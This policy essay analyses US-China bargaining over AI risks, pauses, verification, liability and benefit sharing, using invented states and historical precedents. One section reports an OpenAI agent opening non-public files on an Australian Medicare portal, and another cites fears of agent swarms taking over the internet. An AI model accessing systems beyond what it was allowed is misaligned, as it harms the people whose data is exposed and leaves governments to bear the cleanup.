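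American and Chinese officials seem to have come close to this subject before the May summit. Fudan University, citing The Wall Street Journal, says that the agenda had narrowed to three risks: failures or loss of control of frontier models, uncontrolled autonomous weapons, and large-scale attacks by non-state actors using open-source frontier models. The third risk is real, because a criminal group can use an open model without anyone's permission. But a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why the agenda included attacks using open models but not attacks using models sold by American companies.

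Suppose Besk offers a narrower rule, under which developers withhold only models that show weapons skills in a joint test. Some dangerous models get through, so the rule prevents harm worth 8 to each state instead of 10. Besk's developers lose 1 and Arland's companies gain nothing.

| Rule on weights | Arland gets | Besk gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 2 |
| Narrow | 8 | 7 |

Both states prefer either rule to none, so this is a distributive dispute. On Fearon's assumptions, with a 5% discount rate and no other loss from delay, Arland gives up 8 a year by waiting and hopes to gain an extra 4 a year forever, worth 80 today. It keeps waiting only if Besk's yearly chance of conceding is 8 / 80, or 10%. Besk gives up 2 a year in the hope of an extra 5, worth 100 today, so Arland's yearly chance of conceding must be 2%. The combined chance that one of them concedes is about 12% a year, which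 makes the average wait about 8 years.

If Besk cared about relative gains and subtracted a fifth of Arland's gain from its own, the strict rule would be worth 2 − 2.4, or −0.4, to Besk. Besk would then prefer no agreement, so Arland would have no reason to hold out for the strict rule, and only the narrow rule would be left.

Customer checks and limits on weights also depend on each other. If Besk's open models are nearly as good as Arland's paid ones, a gang that fails Arland's checks can download one from Besk. If Arland sells access to anyone who pays, Besk gains little by withholding its weights. Each government therefore has a fair argument for refusing to go first. Even a joint rule would fail if a developer in a third country published an equally dangerous model. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

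### From nuclear weapons to all military decisions

Countries can pledge to keep humans in control without giving up customers. Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge came six months after their governments held AI talks in Geneva. According to Asia Society, diplomats and national security staff ran those talks, and China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania instead of its arms control department. The talks lapsed with the Biden administration, whereas the pledge did not depend on staff or further meetings.

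According to Bessent, Trump and Xi discussed a much wider subject, human involvement in military decisions, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. No written text of their understanding has appeared, so its content is known only from what Bessent told CNBC the next day. The Straits Times quotes him describing it in at least two ways: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

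These promises differ in practice. Suppose an Arland patrol boat carries a gun that shoots down small drones automatically. The first promise requires a person to take part each time the gun fires. The second allows the gun to fire alone, because shooting down a drone is not a major operation. It might even allow an AI system to choose every target in a war after a general has ordered the first attack.

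The Chinese account is different again. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His statement covers civilian AI too but does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua does not say that the presidents agreed to it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

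Governments have also tried to agree on military AI in larger groups. The 2026 summit on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, produced a declaration that some governments signed and others did not. A government that supports human control may still decline to sign because it objects to one clause or doesn't want to slow its own forces while a rival stays outside. A pledge between two rivals avoids the problem of a rival staying outside, because each gives something up only if its main opponent does too.

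### Little to divide and little to inspect

The nuclear pledge gives the two sides almost nothing to dispute. It transfers no money or technology, and each country keeps all its weapons. It also has little depth, in treaty scholars' terms, because it commits leaders to what they have strong reasons to do anyway. A president who let a machine order a nuclear strike would give up the most important decision of the office.

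A ban on systems that could retaliate without a state's leaders might still burden some states more than others. A state might want such a system if it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack, and a state with fewer weapons or less warning time would have more reason to want one.

A pledge about ordinary military operations could put a country at a much greater disadvantage, because forces that wait for a person's approval may lose to forces that don't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. That may be true of a promise that a person will approve the start of a war, but it is less plausible for a promise that covers every wartime decision.

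Neither pledge is easy to verify. In the 1960s American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile sites, but a missile looks the same from above whether an officer or a program controls it. Inspectors would need access to the command systems that each government guards most closely. Even if they found an officer at every console, a technician could change the software the next day. After an attack, the attacker could forge a log showing that a person had approved it, and the other side would have little chance of proving the forgery.

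A person can also be present without having much control. Suppose an officer in Besk has to approve 200 targets an hour recommended by an AI system, which leaves 18 seconds for each. If the system has been right all week, the officer will probably approve the next target without checking it. Besk could still truthfully say that a human was involved in every decision. Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

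Poor verification does less harm to the nuclear pledge than to the wider one. In Fearon's model, a deal fails when one side can gain by cheating and the other can't detect it soon enough. If a leader gains nothing by handing the launch decision to a machine, they have no reason to cheat. In fast-moving conventional combat, a side could gain a lot by cheating, so the wider pledge needs inspections that neither government is likely to allow.

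### Why a vague pledge may still be worth having

A pledge can influence people inside the government that makes it. If a general in Arland proposes a system that fires without approval, an official who opposes the plan can point out that the president promised Besk not to build one. The official might still lose the argument, but the promise strengthens the case. It helps most if it is public and written down, which is a reason to publish a text even if nobody can check compliance.

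Pledges could also slow a race to automate. Suppose Arland's commanders would rather keep people in charge but believe that Besk is about to remove them. They may remove their own people first for fear of being slower than Besk. If they even half believe a pledge from Besk to keep people in charge, they have some reason to wait. The pledge has no effect if they don't believe it at all, and it leaves them worse prepared if they trust it and Besk breaks it.

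A vague understanding also allows officials to discuss a more precise one. Bessent's November list of subjects for exchange included ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war, and that governments should do this "homework before paying a terrible price". Officers from both countries could work through such cases without revealing how their systems are built. They might ask, for example, whether a person must approve each shot or only the order to begin firing when 50 drones approach a ship.

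Those cases should include accidents, because a pledge of human control can make an accident harder to admit. Suppose one of Arland's automatic coastal batteries malfunctions and hits a Besk warship. Arland could say that no human ordered the shot, which would admit breaking its pledge, or that an officer approved it, which would admit an attack. It may instead say nothing over the incident channel for several hours, when Besk most needs an explanation. A written pledge could reduce this danger by stating that a government which promptly reports a malfunction will not be treated as having broken the pledge.

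## Sharing the risks: limits on development and payment for harm

Even if Arland promptly admits that its coastal battery malfunctioned, Besk may ask it to pay for repairs to Besk's damaged warship. Besk may also ask Arland to stop improving its automatic weapons until engineers know what went wrong. Diplomats can call both requests "sharing the risks" of AI, but the first is about who pays when a system harms people abroad, and the second is about who gives up progress to reduce harm.

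### A leader six months ahead

Suppose Arland's best AI model is six months ahead of Besk's. The real gap may be similar, since ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. Count each month of progress as one point, so that Arland starts at 100 and Besk at 94, and assume that both normally improve at the same speed. They are considering three rules for the coming year:

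- Under an equal pause, both stop for six months.
- Under a leader-only pause, Arland stops for six months and Besk carries on.
- Under a common ceiling, neither may go above 103.

| Rule | Arland after a year | Besk after a year | Arland's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 112 | 106 | 6 |
| Equal pause | 106 | 100 | 6 |
| Leader-only pause | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| Common ceiling | 103 | 103 | 0 |

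The ceiling holds Arland back for longer than Besk, although it sounds the fairest because it sets the same limit for both. Arland reaches it after three months and then waits for nine, while Besk keeps improving until the ninth month and waits for three. An equal pause delays both states by six months and leaves Besk as far behind as before.

To see how the two states would rank the rules, suppose that each gains 2 for every point by which a rule holds back the world's most advanced model, because safety researchers get more time. Each loses 1 for every point of its own progress it gives up. Each point of lead is also worth 1, so if Arland's 6-point lead disappears, Arland loses 6 and Besk gains 6.

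| Rule | Worth to Arland | Worth to Besk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pause | 6 | 6 |
| Leader-only pause | 0 | 18 |
| Common ceiling | 3 | 21 |

Arland likes the equal pause best and Besk likes it least. Both would still prefer either the equal pause or the ceiling to no agreement, so their dispute is distributive. If the lead matters twice as much to each of them, the ceiling is worth −3 to Arland, and the equal pause is the only rule it will sign.

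Besk may refuse the equal pause too if it is catching up. Suppose it improves 50% faster than Arland and would catch up within the year without a deal. An equal pause would leave it three points behind. If each point of lead is again worth 1, Besk gains 12 from the slower frontier, but loses 9 from its own forgone progress and 3 from the remaining gap, so the deal is worth nothing to it.

These figures assume that Besk's speed doesn't depend on Arland's. ChinaTalk argues that it partly does, because a developer just behind the leader can train on the leader's answers, copy methods the leader has proven, or steal secrets. It estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If Besk's progress halves when Arland produces nothing new to copy, a six-month pause by Arland alone shortens its lead by three months instead of six, and is worth 3 to Arland even though Besk has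 promised nothing.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement to slow its own companies, though it expects limits on computing power to take away a chunk of the American lead. The loss would be smaller than it sounds because each improvement takes several times more computing power than the last. If each takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power loses only about a third of an improvement.

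All this depends on the size of the American lead over China, which nobody has measured well. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report, puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at most. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), Chinese models are already as capable as American ones by some measures. A government that thinks it has caught up will not agree to a rule that treats it as behind.

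### Proposals and answers in 2026

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* avoids choosing between such rules. Its signatories asked only for the tools to slow down, not for anyone to do so yet, which made it easy to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

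Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and asked companies to slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. In 6 to 12 months, he feared, such a swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's.
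2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

24 Chasa's Bulgarian article *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* lists several possible deals that Amodei described for the third step. Governments could ban clearly dangerous uses, test models together before release, or limit how fast AI improves itself. They could also agree on a broader slowdown or pause, but he thought this unlikely soon because a country could cheat and the others would struggle to find out.

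Amodei also wanted to protect the American lead. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. His proposal was therefore like the equal pause, with extra measures to keep the follower from catching up.

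Chinese officials and state media attacked those measures in particular. The Korea Times reports that the state-run Global Times accused Amodei of filling his essay with "containment provisions". The Global Times also claimed that his real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI. This is some evidence that Beijing objected to the terms rather than to a slowdown itself, though a government that opposed both would also find the chip controls a convenient target.

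Beijing's own position is more general. Xi wants AI to stay under human control, and in 2025 he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Neither statement includes a limit on how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it.

President Trump has rejected limits more directly. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Before the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint. In November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow anything "to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said it had "some bad elements" to manage carefully, according to Anews' *US opposes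 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). If he means this, the United States prefers no agreement to any of the three rules in the example, and the two governments have no dispute over terms to settle.

His administration has still held back some American models. By July it had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. Trump seems to object to limits that foreigners help to write, or to limits on development rather than release. Some in Congress want much stricter limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

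At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. He asked instead for American laws on risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. For example, he suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. This would work more like the equal pause than the ceiling, since it would slow every company by the same number of days, whether it was ahead or behind. But an American law would bind only companies under American jurisdiction, so relative to China it would be a leader-only pause.

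### What inspectors would have to see

Anthropic said at the same time that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside the company could know, since nobody else saw the original date or will see the work begin. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Beijing would want better evidence before slowing its own companies.

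The inspections would depend on the rule. For an equal pause, inspectors have to know that neither country has a large training run under way. They can find big data centres from their buildings and power supply, but an idle-looking laboratory could rent chips elsewhere, and a busy data centre could be running a chatbot or training a model. For a common ceiling, they have to test each country's best model, including any a company has kept secret. They would also need an agreed way to measure capability, and the researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A leader-only pause is the easiest to check because only Arland has to open its laboratories, but Arland has the least reason to sign it.

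In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones without being in the laboratory. Each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a full log of the training run. Inspectors would then collect the records from a random sample of chips, check that the fingerprints matched the log, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the log was accurate. They would also have to know where nearly all the advanced chips were, because a country could train a forbidden model on undeclared chips. In China's case, smuggled chips would leave a serious gap in that knowledge.

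Amodei relies more on people. He proposes embedded evaluators who would watch how a company trains and tests its models, much like the supervisors who work inside some banks. According to 24 Chasa, he wants them to publish their main findings without the company's edits. This could work well under a domestic law. Under an agreement between rivals, however, an inspector with an employee's access could also learn how to build the model, and Arland would have trouble telling whether Besk's inspectors were spying.

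Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly. If Besk can train in secret for six months before anyone notices, it has already closed a six-month gap, and Arland's threat to resume its own training comes too late to undo that. This agreement could therefore fail because of a detection delay that might be tolerable under an arms control treaty.

Before Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel, Chatham House judged that enforceable agreements on AI were then "politically untenable" for both countries. It argued that China cannot accept inspections that open its confidential model weights and training processes to third parties, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home.

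Inspection methods like Shavit's might ease the Chinese objection, since inspectors would see much less of the model, although nobody has used them on this scale. The American objection is less convincing. A domestic law does nothing about a dangerous model in China, and a government worried about one would have a reason to accept limits in exchange for Chinese ones. Chatham House may be right about what this administration wants, but a different president could have other priorities.

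It also expects that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, predicts the same in Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He expects a deadly accident to push Trump into negotiating with Xi directly, because a treaty would need the Senate's approval. But Harris says the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist today. Without it, the two presidents could agree to a pause that neither trusted. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on this verification technology now, even though they are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm.

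### The files in Australia

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government runs the portal, so its staff had to work out which files the agent had opened, fix the security flaw and decide whom to warn. Taxpayers bore the cost of this work unless OpenAI agreed to cover it.

No international rule required OpenAI or the American government to pay. There is no treaty on liability for AI. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its own officials and of people acting on its instructions, but usually not for those of a private company. A state must also not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, as the International Court of Justice held in 1949 after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships.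 That rule would help Australia only if American officials had known about the agent and done nothing. Australia could still sue OpenAI in an ordinary court, where it might have to prove both carelessness and a measurable loss.

The Paris Declaration doesn't fill the gap either, since its passage on liability creates no rule and concerns only large-scale damage.

A government has paid for a private company's damage before. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada paid the United States $350,000 for the earlier damage, and in 1938 arbitrators awarded another $78,000. But the arbitrators had authority only because both governments had agreed in a treaty to accept their decision.

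### A satellite in the Canadian north

Space law goes much further. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state is liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The state is also liable for private launches from its territory. The victim's government makes the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and doesn't have to go to the other country's courts first. If the two governments can't settle within another year, either can ask for a claims commission. The commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be. This compromise suited the Soviet Union, which opposed compulsory arbitration.

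The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 tested these rules on 24 January 1978, when it broke up over northern Canada with a nuclear reactor on board. Pieces fell across a huge area of the Northwest Territories, and some were dangerously radioactive, but nobody was hurt. Canadian and American teams searched for debris until October.

| | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Canada's total cost | About 13.97 million |
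| Canada's claim, January 1979 | About 6.04 million |
| Soviet payment, agreed in April 1981 | 3 million |

Canada claimed only the extra cost of the search and clean-up, leaving out expenses such as its soldiers' ordinary pay. More than three years after the crash, it received about half of what it had claimed, or about a fifth of its total cost. The Soviet Union paid without admitting legal liability.

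The convention covers death, injury and damage to property but doesn't mention the cost of looking for debris, so the two governments could argue over it. Canada said that radioactive pieces on the ground were themselves damage to property. Australia would have a harder time under a similar AI convention, because opening a file doesn't damage it and most of the cost lies in finding out what happened. Governments that want an AI liability rule to cover cases like the Medicare portal would have to list investigation costs explicitly.

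The convention still helped Canada by giving its officials a deadline, a procedure and a standard that did not require proof of Soviet carelessness. The officials also knew whose satellite it was. An agent that works through rented computers in several countries may leave no evidence of whose it is, although in the Australian case the agent's origin is known.

### No payment after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union paid other states nothing after the much larger Chernobyl accident of 1986. West Germany compensated its own farmers for contaminated produce. Britain restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep on thousands of farms, some of them until 2012, and compensated the farmers itself.

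The Soviet Union had not joined either of the nuclear liability treaties that existed then, and its officials argued that other governments had overreacted. Several governments considered claims or reserved the right to make one, but none pursued a formal claim, partly because the law was uncertain. Governments with reactors of their own may also have been reluctant to set a precedent that could cost them heavily after an accident at home.

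States finished the notification convention within months. They took until 1997 to adopt stronger liability rules and a convention that adds public money when the operator's compensation runs out, and that convention took effect only in 2015. We would expect this order if rules on payment are harder to agree on than rules on warnings. Under the nuclear treaties, the plant's operator pays regardless of fault, usually up to a limit, and must carry insurance. AI companies might prefer this arrangement to unlimited claims, and their governments might prefer it to paying for the harm themselves.

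Either system would cost the country with the most frontier companies more than it would cost its rivals. Suppose that each year Arland's AI systems do damage worth 30 units in Besk, and Besk's do damage worth 10 units in Arland. If companies had to pay for the harm they caused, they might take more care, at a cost of 2 units to each country, and halve the damage.

| | No liability rule | Liability rule | Change |
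|---|---|---|---|
| Arland's yearly cost | 10 | 17 | 7 worse |
| Besk's yearly cost | 30 | 7 | 23 better |

Together the two countries save 16 a year, but Arland refuses because it loses 7. Besk could still win Arland over with a side payment, something of value given in return for accepting the deal, as long as it was worth more than 7 and less than 23 a year. Besk's voters may object to paying Arland to clean up after Arland's own companies. The two main launching states in the early years of space law, the United States and the Soviet Union, were more evenly matched, because each might have to pay for damage caused by its own satellites and might suffer damage from the other's. Australia has no frontier AI companies for Americans to claim against, so it would need to offer something else that Washington wants.

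## Sharing the benefits

Australia has no frontier AI companies, but it is a rich ally of the United States and might find something to offer. Many poorer countries have no such companies either, and much less to bargain with. They want a share of the money AI earns and access to its capabilities. Governments of every kind say these countries should have both, but by early December 2026 hardly any had promised them a specific amount of anything.

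### Five things a country could share

Suppose Arland wants to help Coria, a poor country with 60 million people and no AI companies.

| What Arland shares | What Arland loses | How Coria could check delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The sum itself | Bank records and audited accounts |
| Use of its companies' models | The cost of running them, and sales to anyone who would have paid | Logs of use, and test accounts in Coria |
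| Computing power | Chips or data-centre time that its own researchers could have used | Tests of how many hours are really available |
| Skills | Teachers' time, and perhaps some customers if Coria's engineers become competitors | Class lists, and later surveys of what graduates do |
| A vote in decisions about AI | The freedom to decide alone | The voting rules, and a record of votes that Arland lost |

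A vote is closer to power sharing and falls outside the definition of benefit sharing used here. It belongs in the list because developing countries ask for it, and because granting it may be a bigger sacrifice for Arland than giving money.

Money is easy to count, but a government can relabel old aid as new. Suppose Arland already gives Coria $500 million a year for schools. If it promises another $200 million for AI and then cuts the school money to $300 million, an auditor will find that Arland paid the full $200 million, but Coria will still receive $500 million a year in total.

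Access to AI models is hard to value. Arland might announce accounts worth $100 million at list prices, although running them costs its companies only $20 million and half the users would have been happy with the free version. The value of donated computing power also depends on what Coria already has. A university with four hours of electricity a day can't do much with a room full of chips, though its staff could use a data centre abroad if their internet connection works. It is easy to count the people who finish a training course, but it takes years to learn whether the best of them stayed in Coria or took jobs in Arland.

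### Growth, independence and influence

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the British research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes three motives for sharing.

One motive for sharing the benefits of AI is economic growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and people in poor countries own fewer computers and often lack a reliable connection, so the gains from AI may reach them late. A donor with this motive will look for whatever raises incomes or saves lives soonest, and will care little whose model is used.

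Another is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to build or shape the AI it uses instead of depending on foreign companies. A cheap subscription does little to give a country this ability, which depends more on chips, data and trained engineers.

The third motive is geopolitical. A leading state may share AI to win allies, to find customers for its companies or to weaken a rival's influence. It may also give away tools that detect epidemics or stop hackers, because these threats cross borders. In the summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that people who care about self-determination see the receiver's dependence as a drawback, but the giver may find it attractive.

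Two governments can therefore both support benefit sharing but want different deals. In these invented figures, Arland gains from selling Coria's ministries a service they will find hard to stop using, while Coria gains more from having its own equipment.

| Package | Arland gets | Coria gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap accounts with Arland's AI companies | 3 | 4 |
| Chips and training for a data centre in Coria | 1 | 8 |

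Each government prefers either package to none, so this is a distributive dispute. Under Fearon's assumptions, with a 5% discount rate and no other loss from delay, the average wait would be about 13 years. The governments could avoid most of that wait by mixing the packages, for example with accounts this year and a small data centre later.

Often, no deal will be acceptable to both sides. If the data centre costs Arland more than it gets in return, and Coria will accept nothing else, Arland will refuse. A slow negotiation over benefits is evidence for the theory of distributive disputes only if the states that would pay want some version of the deal.

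### How unevenly the gains may fall

Estimates of AI's effect on different countries vary in what they measure as well as in their results.

*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Their model of the world economy included each country's mix of industries, how well prepared it is to use AI, and its access to data and technology. In the model, better preparation and access in poorer countries narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

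A gap in percentage income gains can be much wider in money. Suppose AI raises incomes by 5% for a billion people in rich countries who earn an average of $50,000 a year, and by 2% for 700 million people in poor countries who earn $1,000. The average gain is $2,500 a person in the rich countries and $20 in the poor ones. Coria's diplomats could ask for a fair share in at least two ways.

| What "fair" means | Yearly transfer to the poor countries | Share of the rich countries' gain |
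|---|---|---|
| Everyone's income rises by 5% | $21 billion | Less than 1% |
| Everyone gains the same number of dollars | About $1 trillion | About 41% |

One version costs almost fifty times as much as the other. In Fearon's model, a wide gap between rival deals causes delay, and here disagreement over what "fair" means is enough to create one. The incomes are rounded and the percentages are invented, but any roughly similar gap between rich and poor would give a similar result.

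The IMF estimate depends heavily on its assumption about how much AI will raise productivity, which nobody knows. Dennis and colleagues note that some economists expect a modest effect, while others think governments should plan for automation that greatly speeds up growth within a decade. The estimate also dates from April 2025, and AI systems have improved a lot since then. Poor countries could do better than the IMF estimates if AI gives them cheap medical advice where doctors are scarce, or worse if it replaces their call centres.

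UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, projected in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that the AI market would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. This is a forecast of sales, so it is a better guide to who will earn money from AI than to who will benefit from using it. If a free chatbot helps a farmer save a crop, for example, the forecast doesn't include that benefit.

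The UN Development Programme was more optimistic about Asia and the Pacific. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), it suggested that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 22% larger than it would otherwise have been. But the region includes both Singapore and Afghanistan, and the report's main warning is that AI could widen the gap between such countries.

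### What governments have agreed

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States. In July it adopted one drafted by China, on helping developing countries build their AI skills and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's text, even while the United States was restricting China's access to chips. The two countries could agree easily because the resolutions aren't binding and don't commit any country to a particular transfer.

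At India's AI summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that came with a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked there for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. In a submission to the UN that April, GSA (2026) still listed the fund among proposals to build on.

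The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, took almost two years to set up and convene. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, governments agreed to create it in September 2024, settled how it would work in August 2025 and launched it that September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

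The Dialogue's subjects include access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing for developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But it cannot oblige anyone to provide them. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue produces no binding outputs, and that its summary has less political weight because the two co-chairs write it without negotiating the text.

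The co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They called sustained investment essential and said that countries need the capacity to use AI as well as access to it, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* mentions calls for more spending on computing power, data and skills, but such calls don't establish who will pay.

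Some participants had asked for firmer measures. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for more finance for AI infrastructure in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). It also wanted governments to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, so that countries could control how companies collect their data and could benefit when companies use it. Money for developing countries would then be payment for something they supply rather than aid, which may be easier to defend to taxpayers in rich countries but harder for AI companies to accept.

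The EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars argues that universal access to AI is the only recurring theme in the Dialogue that could lead to commitments, since governments there disagreed about human rights and said little about where to deal with threats to peace. If so, a UN forum might agree on benefits before safety, the reverse of the order expected between rivals. The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. By then, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next co-chairs should be working towards common understandings on priorities.

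### China's new organisation

China has gone furthest in creating an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

Other reports support this number. The Russian news site 360.ru, citing the agency RIA Novosti, names 27 signatories besides Russia and China. Twelve of the 29 are Asian and ten are African, which matches the regional counts in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The business news service Yicai reported that by 9 November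 a Chinese spokesperson counted 38 founding members.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and the spokesperson said no other country had ratified it earlier. The Russian government's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru, a Russian business site. The site gives the same date for the agreement itself, but this may only be when Russia finished its own procedure.

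The agreement refers to "shared benefits". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists wider access to AI technology and services among the organisation's objectives. Its main listed functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. These could all help Coria, but Coria could not complain to anyone if it did not receive its share. Common standards might also help Chinese companies sell abroad if they resemble the standards those companies already use.

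The day after the ceremony, President Xi made a more definite offer of 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing states at the UN, each would get about 37. That is a small transfer, but an auditor could check whether China delivered it.

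| Initiative | Transfer promised | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions, March and July 2024 | None with an amount | Announced |
| Declaration of India's summit, February 2026 | None with an amount | Announced |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | None | The forum operates, but has no transfer to carry out |
| WAICO, July 2026 | None with an amount | Announced; members are still ratifying and setting up the organisation |
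| China's training offer, July 2026 | 5,000 places | Announced, with the number specified |

At this time, governments had also only announced the US-China incident channel. They therefore had no completed agreement on either warnings or benefits, though the two differed in how close each was to having rules that somebody could follow.

### What 1,500 submissions can tell us

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, academics and campaigners. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that most of the other groups, including companies and academics, ranked safety first.

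This is useful evidence that governments want help with AI, and it counts against the idea that benefit sharing comes late because few of them care about it.

However, the result can't show that governments care less about safety. Each respondent could choose at most four of seven themes on the questionnaire, which OECD (2026) reproduces in its own reply. Suppose 100 governments replied, 90 of them chose capacity-building and 86 chose safety. Capacity-building would come first, yet at least 76 governments would have chosen both. The result also doesn't show what any government would give up for capacity-building, or whether the few governments rich enough to pay for it were among those that chose it. Some may also have wanted the capacity to test and regulate AI, which is itself a safety measure.

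### A promise to pay later

Companies could share the gains without waiting for governments. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The company would measure its profits as a share of world economic output and pay a higher rate on each successive slice, as people do with income tax.

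Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a company makes $3 trillion in profit, or 2.5% of that output. The rates below are illustrative.

| Slice of profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion (up to 0.1% of world output) | 0% | Nothing |
| Next $1,080 billion (up to 1%) | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| Last $1,800 billion (above 1%) | 20% | $360 billion |

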